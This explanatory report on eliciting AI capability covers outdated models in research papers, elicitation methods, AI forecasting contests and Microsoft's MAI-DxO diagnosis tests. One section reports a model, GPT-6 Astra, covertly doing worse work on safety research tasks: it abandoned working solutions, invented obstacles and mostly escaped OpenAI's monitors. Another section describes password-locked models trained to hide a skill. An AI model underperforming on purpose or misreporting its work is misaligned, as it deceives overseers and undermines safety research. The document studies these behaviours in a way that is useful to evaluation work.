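OpenAI noticed the problem with ARC-AGI-3 because it knew its own models well. Most researchers who test models know less about them, and many use outdated ones. Gringras and Salahshoor audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields including medicine, law, coding, education and science. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the strongest public model on an index of capability, and the gap grew by about 4 points a year.

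The size of the gap depends on uncertain assumptions about when the models were tested. Only 18.4% of the papers with full text give the date of the test. For the others, the audit assumes that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. If researchers ran a test in January and published the results in December, the audit compares their model with the best one available in June, which makes the model look further behind than it was. This may be one reason the median gap is only 3.52 points among papers that state the date.

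Old models also appear to be common in recent papers. In 810 of 8,775 papers from 2025, the best model was GPT-3.5 or older. But only 174 of the 810 name GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others just refer to "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor assumed meant GPT-3.5. When they instead guessed the version from the date, the median gap across all papers fell to 9.01 points, so this assumption matters less than the one about test dates.

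Readers often can't check the conditions for themselves. As noted earlier, only about a fifth of the full-text articles on reasoning models state whether reasoning was on, and among abstracts the share drops to 2.2%. Gringras and Salahshoor also cite a review of 159 medical papers in leading journals, in which about half gave the exact prompt and 6.3% mentioned whether the model had access to the web. Yet about half of the abstracts in the audit draw conclusions about "AI" in general. (Gringras and Salahshoor propose a reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, to deal with these omissions.)

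None of this proves that a particular paper is wrong. The audit did not rerun any tests, and a newer model may misread the same X-rays as an old one. Gringras and Salahshoor also expected papers with negative conclusions to have used models that were more out of date than those in papers with positive conclusions, but their results did not meet the standard of evidence they had set in advance. The audit therefore does not establish that outdated models are why some papers find that AI performs badly.

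To illustrate how small handicaps multiply, researchers used published scores on a programming test to calculate that a badly configured model could show only about 12% of what the best system can do. They acknowledge that some steps in the calculation change the model as well as the setting. The step meant to show the effect of a missing scaffold, for example, also replaces Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Part of the loss therefore comes from the weaker model, and the calculation can't separate that part from the effect of the setting.

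### How evaluators look for abilities a model has not shown

To find abilities that a model has not shown, evaluators use the prompts, tools, scaffolds and repeated attempts described earlier. Sometimes they also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples of the task.

Whether a model has access to a tool can affect how its failure is interpreted. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute about puzzles in which a model sees how one string of letters changes and must change another in the same way. Models did at least as well as the average person. When Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, the models did worse, and they concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting the positions of letters, which language models do badly unless they can run a program. If Webb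 and colleagues are right, a model that fails without the tool may still be able to reason by analogy. But if counting is part of the skill being tested, the tool performs part of that skill for the model.

A thorough search can proceed as follows:

1. The evaluators divide the tasks into a practice set and a test set.
2. They fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it a scaffold with a command line and a way to keep track of long tasks.
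3. They read the records of failed practice runs and sort the failures by how easy they would be to fix.
4. They improve the prompts, tools or training, and repeat the process until they have dealt with the main causes of failure.
5. They run the test set, correct only the failures that are plainly unrelated to ability, and let the others count.

On any task, evaluators can easily fix software errors, refusals, and a model's tendency to submit its answer unchecked with most of its budget left. Fixing other failures involves a trade-off. For example, if a model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of time, telling it to hurry would help on that task but could cause mistakes on the next. Evaluators should make these changes on practice tasks, because tuning the model to individual test tasks would inflate the score. A practice score far above the test score is a sign that evaluators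 have fitted their methods too closely to the practice tasks.

Suppose a model passes 20 of 50 test tasks, or 40%. The evaluators find that 6 of the 30 failures came from refusals or software errors. If they fix these runs and the model then passes 4 of them, its score rises to 48%. If they save time by counting all 6 as passes, it rises to 52%.

The higher figure suits a safety assessment, which needs an upper limit on what the model can do. In a comparison with people, it would favour the model unless the testers also discounted people's errors from misreading the instructions or pressing the wrong key. Dentella and colleagues gave people some help of this kind by dropping participants who failed the attention checks.

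Evaluators who want to rank models may deliberately put less effort into finding the best setup for each one. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes the upkeep of a public collection of more than 70 tests. When a model fails every task in a test, contributors read the records to check for an obvious, fixable cause. But they don't tune prompts or scaffolds for each model, because there are too many techniques to try and the best ones differ between models. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that an untuned prompt may suit one model better than another. Not tuning keeps the procedure consistent, but the scores aren't necessarily the best that each model can do.

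They also check new versions of a test by running leading models on part of it and comparing the scores with published ones. Differences of more than 5% are fairly common, because the original researchers often leave out details of the model's settings. Poor reporting can therefore make it hard to repeat a test, let alone improve on it.

### Testing the search on a model with a hidden skill

When a search finds nothing, the model may lack the ability or the search may have been too weak. Evaluators can check the search on password-locked models like those in *The Elicitation Game*, in four steps:

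1. Researchers measure a model's score on a task it can do.
2. They train the model to do badly on that task unless the prompt contains a password.
3. Evaluators who don't know the password try to raise the score.
4. The researchers compare the evaluators' best score with the score the model gets when it sees the password.

Suppose the model scores 70% with the password and 20% without it. If better prompts raise the lower score to 35%, they have recovered 15 of the 50 missing points, or 30%. If fine-tuning raises the lower score to 65%, it has recovered 90%. For this model at least, prompting alone would have missed most of the hidden ability.

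Fine-tuning needs an extra check, because it might teach the skill instead of revealing it. The researchers can give the same training to a similar model that never had the skill. If that model also reaches 65%, the training probably taught the task, but if it stays near 20%, the first model probably already had the ability but didn't show it.

Success on the artificial model doesn't guarantee that the search will work on ordinary models. The researchers installed the hidden behaviour themselves, and if a model learned to hold back in some other way, its full ability might be easier or harder to bring out. But if the search fails even on the artificial model, there is little reason to trust it on a real one.

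### A model that did worse work without saying so

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research and did not tell the user. Nobody had deliberately introduced this behavior. OpenAI staff had seen the model abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles, so they gave it matched coding tasks described either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when they were described as safety research and about 16% when they were described as capabilities research.

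The safety description led the model to complete more than a third fewer items than the other description did. Someone who used only the safety description would have underestimated the model's ability by at least 6 percentage points. The true elicitation gap could be larger, because the model may have held back under both descriptions, and OpenAI's comparison detects only the difference between them.

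OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and that it grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference between the two descriptions. OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The doubts may have led the model to do worse work, or the same training may have produced both.

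OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. An open refusal would also have been easier for testers to handle, because they can see it and count it separately. OpenAI's systems for monitoring its models mostly missed the covert refusals. In an ordinary test, work done this way would have received a low score, and testers would have had little reason to suspect anything but a lack of ability.

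## Have AI systems matched the best human forecasters?

By late 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people in contests where both answered the same questions at the same time, although the margin of error is wide. The most widely quoted claim that AI has matched people comes from a different kind of test, ForecastBench, which compares current AI systems with people who made their forecasts in July 2024.

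### Early tests

In 2023, Schoenegger and Park entered GPT-4 in a live tournament on Metaculus, a website where people compete to forecast world events. With plain prompts, the model did significantly worse than the median of the human entrants. Its forecasts were not significantly better than answering 50% to every question.

In 2024, Halawi and colleagues built a system that searched for news articles before making a forecast. It came close to the accuracy of a human crowd, and *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) attributes the improvement to the web search. The two studies asked different questions, so comparing them doesn't show how much the search improved accuracy. But a model without news is like a political analyst who hasn't seen a newspaper for months, so a low score is weak evidence of how well it can reason about the future.

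Douven also describes a study in which Schoenegger and colleagues took the median forecast of 12 language models on 31 questions. The median forecast's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 people, but with only 31 questions, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

In his own study, Douven asked 15 models about events on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. He told them not to search the internet and to think only briefly, and limited each answer to 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. The models did substantially worse than the market, even when he compared each model with the market's price from the date its training data ended, so that neither side had newer information. That comparison is careful, but the short answers may have hurt models that do better with time to reason.

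His results also show the risk of testing models on old questions. On the full set of questions, the large commercial models appeared 35.8% better than the small ones. On questions that resolved after every model's training data ended, the difference fell to 8.9%. Much of the apparent advantage may have come from the large models having already seen the outcomes.

### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, avoids leaked answers by asking about events that haven't happened yet. Each round has 500 questions of two kinds:

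- 250 dataset questions, which software generates from data series such as share prices, interest rates and Wikipedia statistics.
- 250 market questions, which come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus.

On Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 36 cents on the dollar implies a 36% chance. Metaculus instead combines its users' forecasts. ForecastBench normally gives entrants the market price or crowd forecast along with the question, but that number is ten days old by the time the entrants' forecasts are due.

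The human scores come from 39 superforecasters who made their forecasts once, in July 2024, according to Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a reanalysis by a pseudonymous author. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions had an outcome. AI systems have answered different questions since then, so the institute has to adjust for how hard each set was. For market questions, it subtracts the market's error from the forecaster's:

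adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due

The superforecasters' Brier score on their 57 questions was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. A negative adjusted score means they did better than the market.

The institute then converts the result into a Brier Index, where 100 is perfect and 50 is what someone would get by always answering 50%. If C is the market's average Brier score over all the questions so far, then:

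index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C))

In August 2026, C was 0.0769, which gave the superforecasters an index of 75.6 on market questions. C changes as new questions resolve, so the index of a fixed set of forecasts can rise or fall. Between April and August, the questions became harder for the market, and the superforecasters' index dropped by almost 5 points although their forecasts stayed the same.

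| Index on market questions | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Best AI system | 75.8 | 76.6 |
| Market price on the day forecasts were due | 76.3 | 72.3 |

Scores relative to the market are more informative than the index. In April, the best AI system scored half a point below the market. By August, the best one scored more than 4 points above it, while the superforecasters' lead over the market had changed by less than a point. AI systems therefore made real progress in those months, and the superforecasters did not get worse.

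The adjustment treats the market as an equally good yardstick for both sets of questions, but Dominus found that forecasters in general do better relative to the market on questions that are hard for the market. Correcting for the mix of questions the superforecasters answered would only move their score from −0.0173 to −0.0179. A change in the markets over time could matter more. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because AI systems now trade in these markets, today's entrants are held to a higher standard than the superforecasters were.

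### The claim of parity

In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported that the best model, GPT-4.5, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best one came from Cassi AI. Its scaffold breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters out irrelevant or old results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability.

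The institute tested whether each system's accuracy differed from the superforecasters'. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that if both sides were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. All four values are well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

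A high p-value can mean that two sides are nearly equal or that there are too few data to tell them apart. The human data here are limited because the superforecasters' 57 market questions count as much toward the overall score as their 521 resolved dataset questions. The institute acknowledges that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially and warns that the statistical link between 2024 and the present becomes less reliable over time.

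Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The institute considers these questions the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about one-off events, while forecasters can do well on dataset questions by looking up numbers and calculating how often something has happened. On dataset questions alone, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a provisional leaderboard.

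Provisional rankings can change quickly. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard, but by mid-April only one did, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

### Were the superforecasters under-elicited?

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Its response to the July announcement, *Not So Fast*, argues that the comparison used a fixed human baseline. AI developers had two years to improve their systems, while the people forecast only once, in 2024.

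Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, with little chance to update their forecasts. They had many questions and little time. The company estimates that about eight people answered each question. Even its smallest projects use at least 16, who can discuss the question and revise their answers as news arrives. In the experiments described earlier, teams forecast more accurately than individuals, which supports the objection about working alone.

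In August, Cassi's adjusted score on market questions was −0.0220, which was 0.0047 better than the superforecasters' score. To match it, the superforecasters would have had to lower their Brier score from 0.0830 to 0.0783, an improvement of about 6%. The hour-long training course described earlier improved ordinary forecasters' scores by at least as much. Superforecasters who can already see a market price may gain less from better conditions, but Cassi's lead is small enough that teamwork and updating could plausibly reverse it.

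When the Forecasting Research Institute posted its October 2025 results on a forum, a reader objected that it had compared a single model's forecast with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. That favours the crowd, as explained earlier. Cassi's system combines several models, so the newer comparison is more even in this respect.

Good Judgment's complaint about the questions is harder to assess. It cites a market question on whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and another on whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. It says anyone with a sports database or climate records could answer these, so they resemble dataset questions more than the unfamiliar political problems its clients ask about. But a forecaster can't learn how two ageing players will perform this time just by looking up their past goals. The examples show that the line between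 market and dataset questions is blurred, but they don't show what share of the market questions are easy for AI.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that AI developers can enter many times. With enough entries, one may rank above the superforecasters by luck.

The institute planned to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026, but no results appear to be public as of early December. On 19 November, Alexander (2026) still relied on the July comparison when he wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people at traditional questions. A new round would replace the old baseline, but Good Judgment expects it to have the same main flaw if people again work alone and answer only once.

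### How much of the score comes from the market price?

An entrant that repeats the market price on ForecastBench will get a respectable score, and some models nearly do this. Good Judgment cites the institute's own finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated 0.994 with the prices it was shown. The model gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus recalculated the scores of 527 entries, using 423,396 forecasts on market questions. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries scored significantly worse than the market price and none scored significantly better.

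Dominus describes this as the price the entrants were shown, but the calculation uses the price from the day the forecasts were due, ten days later. The later price is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 compared with 0.0843, so some of the 442 entries may have matched the price the entrants saw. Comparing published scores is more favorable to the entrants. Copying the older price would earn an index of 70.9, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard (75%) score no higher. Copying the later price would earn 72.3, and 88% score no higher. Most entries do not improve on the market by either measure.

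Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the newer price. If we test only these two, without the correction, both beat it, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus defends testing only these two because other people had singled them out weeks before the reanalysis. This defence works for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its human baseline from the start. It is weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out for its high rank on the same leaderboard, because luck may have contributed to that rank.

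#### What the price does for models

The institute runs some models twice on the same questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without it. The models' median index was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. The price improved the score in 29 of 30 runs.

Without the price, these models did barely better than someone who always answers 50%. But they also lacked the tools and scaffolds that outside entrants use, so their score of 51.5 does not measure how well AI can forecast without the price. The 2023 GPT-4 result is similar, because that model also had to answer questions about current affairs without much help.

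When given the price, the models still scored almost 3 points less than they would have by copying it, so their adjustments made the forecasts worse on average. Adding a line to the prompt telling the model to repeat the price would have closed this elicitation gap without making the model any better at forecasting. A higher score after a change of prompt is therefore weak evidence of forecasting skill unless it also exceeds the score for copying the price.

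#### What the price does for people

The superforecasters also saw the market price on all 90 of their market questions, and some used it. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Their index of 75.6 therefore does not measure unaided human judgment either. They scored 4.7 points more than someone who copied the older price, and Cassi's system scored 5.7 points more.

Part of Cassi's advantage could come from using a newer price. A system that searches for current information could find today's price instead of relying on the one from ten days ago. A forecaster that only copies the price would improve its Brier score by 0.0076 by switching to the newer one, which is more than Cassi's lead of 0.0047 over the superforecasters. The superforecasters could have looked up newer prices too, but a person with many questions and little time is less likely than a program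 to do this every time. Outside entrants don't have to disclose how their systems work, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Cassi's system gained anything this way.

About half of the market questions are also weak tests of skill because the market price is within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%. Almost anyone who stays near the price on these questions will do well.

#### Can AI see when the market is wrong?

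The Financial Times tested an AI system on forecasting the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, according to Good Judgment's summary. The system did as well as the market but no better. According to its written reasoning for one meeting, it had relied heavily on trackers of market expectations. The newspaper concluded that the system couldn't yet tell where the market was wrong.

Good Judgment says that its superforecasters, by contrast, have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, they kept their forecast of a Federal Reserve rate cut at 100%, while the market stayed in the low 90s. They were right, but one success is weak evidence for such a confident forecast. Under the Brier score, 100% does better than 92% on average only if the true chance is above 96%, and one cut can't show whether it was 93% or 99%. The sample is also small, because the comparison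 covers only decisions since November 2024 and the Federal Reserve normally makes about eight a year.

### Contests on the same questions

Metaculus runs a contest called FutureEval, which avoids several of ForecastBench's problems. People and AI systems, which Metaculus calls bots, forecast the same questions within days of each other. Metaculus describes the spring 2026 contest as follows:

1. Bots answer about 300 questions over several months, on subjects from elections to petrol prices.
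2. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their record on the site, answer about 100 of the same questions. They have three days for each one, can see each other's forecasts and can discuss the question in comments.
3. The bots answer during the last hour and a half of those three days and can't see the professionals' forecasts.
4. Metaculus selects the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so luck on the shared questions doesn't affect who gets into the team.
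5. It combines each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and compares the results.

For a yes-or-no question where the answer turns out to be yes, the score is:

bot team's score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

If the bots gave the outcome that occurred a 60% chance and the professionals gave it 66%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.66), or about −9.5. A score of zero means both teams did equally well.

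*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led the bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer contest. This is equivalent to the professionals giving 50% to what happened and the bots giving 49.9%. The p-value was 0.935, so the contest provides no evidence that either side was better.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
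| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

The last interval is calculated from the lead and its p-value. It allows either side a real advantage of about 6 points, equivalent to 50% against 47%. The contest therefore rules out a human lead as large as the one in spring 2025, but it doesn't prove that the two sides are equal. The improvement from spring to summer 2026 is far too small to be significant.

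Good Judgment replied to the parity claim in July 2026 by pointing out that Metaculus's professionals had led in every contest "by a large margin". That was true of the results published by then. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring results on 2 September, and the margin was no longer large.

#### Were both sides at their best?

The professionals worked under much better conditions than the superforecasters on ForecastBench. They had days for each question, could learn from each other, and made their forecasts at about the same time as the bots, so the complaints about a frozen baseline and isolated forecasters don't apply to this contest. Good Judgment still objects that the questions are all short-term, so the result may not hold for forecasts about events several years away.

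The timing may slightly favour the bots. They answer just before a question closes, when they can use the latest news, while a professional who answered on the first day and didn't update the forecast has older information. Bot makers can also improve their systems during the season.

In spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots won, they tended to win by more. The bots were behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and ahead on questions that ask for a number, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver. There were few questions of each type, so this pattern may not last.

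Individual rankings favor people more than the team result does. In summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. The individual and team results may differ because the professionals could see each other's forecasts. Learning from one another would raise their individual scores but leave less to gain from taking the median. The bots worked separately, so combining their forecasts may have cancelled more of their errors. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2.

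Adding more bots eventually made the team worse. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in summer, about as bad as the top ten had done in 2024. Most of these bots were weaker than the top ten and pulled the median away from the better forecasts. A fair comparison would match that team with all of Metaculus's human users, not with ten people selected for their record. Someone who saw only its result against those ten would conclude that people are clearly ahead.

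### How much do scaffolds add?

Most of the bots in the top ten run several searches and combine the forecasts of several models. Metaculus also enters simpler bots of its own, which do one round of research, use a prompt of about 30 lines and average five forecasts. One of these came first in early 2025 and another came second that spring, but by spring 2026 the best of them ranked 18th out of 173.

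In autumn 2025, the top five systems with scaffolds beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question. New models were raising simple bots' scores by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimated that a good scaffold was worth about nine months of model progress. At that rate, a lead of 5 to 11 points equals about six months to a year of progress.

In November 2026, Alexander estimated that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems, though this estimate may already be out of date. If it is right, whether AI has matched the best people depends on which AI someone uses. A person who types a question into a chatbot may get a less accurate answer than a company that buys forecasts from a specialist, which gets something close to the systems in these contests.

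Changing a simple setting, such as reasoning effort, can also make a large difference. Metaculus ran eight models at normal and higher reasoning effort, and all eight did better at the higher setting. GPT-5.1's average score against Metaculus's other simple bots rose from 4.6 to 11.3. The choice of search provider made no clear difference.

### Results from the Metaculus Cup

People and bots also compete as individuals in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with about fifty questions each season. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and a system from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On 20 August, before the summer contest had ended, bots held five of the top ten places, including first.

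The second result comes from *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, but he considers the Cup more like an exhibition match than a strict test. A contest with fifty questions and many entrants will usually have a lucky winner, so the top few places are weaker evidence of average ability than the team scores in FutureEval.

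De Neufville thinks AI's main advantage is how much research it can do in a short time. He estimates that a language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the website of Ethiopia's election board. A short time limit would therefore hold people back more than AI.

He also notes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. Human scores in an open contest may therefore partly reflect help from AI. Banning AI would let organisers measure people's own judgment, but under conditions that fewer and fewer forecasters work in.

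### A survey of people is not a market

ForecastBench uses two human baselines, a survey of superforecasters and the market price. An AI system can beat one and lose to the other, partly because the two baselines reflect information from different times.

Suppose researchers ask a group of experts on 1 May how likely a government is to fall by August, and the experts say 65%. The market price is 60% that day. By 1 June, after two ministers resign, the price has risen to 80%. An AI system then forecasts 75%, and the government falls in July.

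| Forecast | Date | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1 May | 65% | 0.123 |
| Market | 1 May | 60% | 0.160 |
| AI system | 1 June | 75% | 0.063 |
| Market | 1 June | 80% | 0.040 |

The AI system does better than the experts, but it also had information about the resignations. It does worse than the market did on the day of its forecast, while the experts did better than the market on the day of theirs. ForecastBench adjusts for this by comparing each forecast with the market price on the date the forecast was due, which would put the experts ahead of the AI system in this example.

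The two baselines also represent different groups of people. In a survey, researchers choose the participants, who have to answer every question they are given, including those they know little about. In a market, people choose questions they think they understand, and those trading real money have a reason to correct a price they think is wrong. A market price therefore often reflects more knowledge than a survey, but nobody can say exactly whose. Some traders may be AI systems, in which case the market is not a purely human baseline.

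The right baseline is again whatever the AI system would replace, such as a ministry's panel of experts. If a market covers the question, the ministry can look up the price for free, so the AI system is worth paying for only if it improves on that price. Most questions that ministries and companies ask have no market. The score of 51.5 for models without a price suggests that a system's results on market questions may not carry over to these cases, although systems with good scaffolds would probably do better.

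### Questions that the contests leave out

Most contest questions are about whether something will happen, but decision-makers often want to know what will happen if they choose one option over another. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that, as of November 2026, AI was probably still behind the best superforecasters on these questions, but they were waiting for results from a new experiment.

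Humans and AI can also score equally while both are too inaccurate to rely on. In summer 2026, the best human and AI forecasters both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI did solve one, and a contest would have scored the two sides equally. Events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, but Alexander reports that both kinds of forecaster have underestimated the pace of AI progress every year.

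## Do AI systems diagnose better than doctors, or were the doctors held back?

The doctors in the best-known recent comparison were held back, but letting them use reference materials removed only about a quarter of the AI system's lead. That comparison was Microsoft's test of MAI-DxO (the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator), which uses a language model to simulate a panel of five doctors. Microsoft tested human doctors with and without reference materials, so we can calculate the effect of that one handicap.

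### How the test works

The test uses 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, such as a man in Argentina with a fever, low blood oxygen and cloudy patches on his lung scans. Nori and colleagues describe what happens next:

1. The doctor or AI system asks questions or orders tests.
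2. A language model called the gatekeeper, which has the full case file, reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. It refuses vague ones.
3. If the file doesn't contain a requested result, the gatekeeper invents one that fits the case. In an early version it replied that the result was not available, which told players they were on the wrong track.
4. The doctor or AI system commits to one diagnosis, and another language model grades it from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct.
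5. The software adds up what the tests would have cost.

The gatekeeper and the grading both seem reliable. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and judged that none gave away the diagnosis. They also graded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the automatic grade on only five, usually because it was too strict.

### What changed when doctors could look things up

For the 2025 preprint, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 doctors, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists. The doctors were right 19.9% of the time on average, and the best of them was right 41% of the time. They could take as long as they liked and order any test, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. A doctor who recognised the right type of disease but got its cause or location wrong received no credit, even if the answer would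 have sent the patient to the right specialist.

The doctors could not consult online sources, textbooks or colleagues. King and Nori (2025) say in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that this allowed "a fair comparison to raw human performance".

Microsoft's October 2026 paper in *Science* came closer to normal practice by including doctors who could use textbooks and online references. It also added a second set of cases, more typical ones from emergency departments. EconoTimes reported the scores below.

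| Cases and conditions | Doctors | MAI-DxO | AI system's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cases, doctors without references | 22% | 83% | 61 points |
| Hard cases, doctors with references | 36% | 83% | 47 points |
| Emergency cases | 47% | 80% | 33 points |

Letting the doctors use references cut the AI system's 61-point lead by 14 points, or 23%. The ratio of the scores changed more. Microsoft announced in 2025 that its system was more than four times as accurate as doctors, and Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reported that it was more than twice as accurate. Most of that change came from the doctors' better conditions, since the AI system's score hardly moved.

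The references helped more here than in the study by McDuff and colleagues, where searching added about 8 points. Those doctors had the whole case from the start. References may be more useful to a doctor who still has to decide what to ask and which tests to order, although the two studies also scored answers differently.

The AI system beat the doctors even when it spent less. According to DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese article about the *Science* paper, doctors with references ordered tests and visits costing an average of $4,725 per case. A version of MAI-DxO with a limited budget spent $2,241 and was right 80.9% of the time.

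### Generalists working alone on specialists' cases

The main remaining objection is that Microsoft tested only generalists working alone, although such cases usually go to specialists or teams. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that medicine is too large for any one person to master, while an AI system can combine a generalist's breadth with a specialist's depth. They ask whether AI should be compared with individual doctors or with whole hospital teams, but don't answer the question.

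The reply explains why the AI system did well, but it doesn't show that the system would beat a team of doctors. To match it, a team would need to score 47 points more than a single generalist with references, which is over three times the gain from the references. Pooling could produce a gain that large, as in the earlier example of the programmers. If five doctors each had an independent 36% chance of naming the right diagnosis, at least one would name it in 89% of cases (1 − 0.64⁵). But generalists are likely to miss the same rare diseases. A team of specialists would have more varied knowledge, but nobody knows how it would score.

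The emergency cases weaken the objection because they are closer to everyday medicine, and the AI system still led by 33 points. However, DoNews reports that the study's doctors came mainly from general practice and general internal medicine. Emergency doctors might have done better.

The right human baseline is whoever the system would replace. At a remote clinic with no specialist within reach, that is the one family doctor, working with a textbook, and at a large teaching hospital it is the specialists on staff.

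The hard cases also leave out patients who are healthy or have harmless complaints, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. Testing the doctors under better conditions would not fix this flaw. A system that suspected a rare disease in every patient might do well on these cases but cause a lot of needless testing in a family practice.

### How much came from the software and how much from the model?

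MAI-DxO can direct different language models, and Microsoft also tested the models alone with a short prompt. The table shows results for hard cases. The o3 results come from the 2025 preprint, the GPT-5 results come from DoNews, and the other two come from a Ukrainian news article, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026).

| Model | Alone, short prompt | With MAI-DxO | Gain |
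|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | almost 69% | about 22 points |
| o3 | 78.6% | 81.9% | 3.3 points |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 83.2% | 4.3 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | almost 87% | about 15 points |

Most of the lead over doctors comes from the model. GPT-5 with the short prompt beat doctors with references by about 43 points, and the MAI-DxO software added about 4 more. Choosing a strong model also mattered more than adding the software to a weak one, since GPT-5 alone scored about 10 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash with MAI-DxO.

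With the software, the score rose by only about 5 points from o3 to GPT-5.5. With just the short prompt, GPT-5.5 scored lower than both older OpenAI models. That prompt seems to have under-elicited GPT-5.5, and anyone who compared the models using it alone would have ranked the best model third.

MAI-DxO works partly by making the model reconsider its first hypothesis. DoNews describes a patient who kept falling, bruised easily and had bleeding gums and loose teeth. GPT-5 alone investigated nerve disorders and never found the cause. With MAI-DxO, the model connected the bleeding gums to the patient's earlier stomach surgery and a diet with little fruit, tested for vitamin C and diagnosed scurvy.

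The software also reduced the average cost of tests in GPT-5's hard cases from $8,409 to $5,430. On emergency cases, it made little difference to accuracy or cost, and GPT-5.5 was right about 85% of the time with or without it. Microsoft's researchers told reporters that gains shrink as models approach the highest possible score. That fits the table, where the models with the lowest scores gained most, so a hospital with a strong model and ordinary emergency patients may not need the software.

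The models may have seen the answers in training, because the cases were published before the test. Nori and colleagues kept the 56 newest cases hidden while they developed MAI-DxO, and most of these appeared after the models' training data ended. The system did about as well on them as on the older cases. This check is weaker for GPT-5.5, because OpenAI released it in April 2026, after the journal had published all 304 cases.

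### Records from real emergency patients

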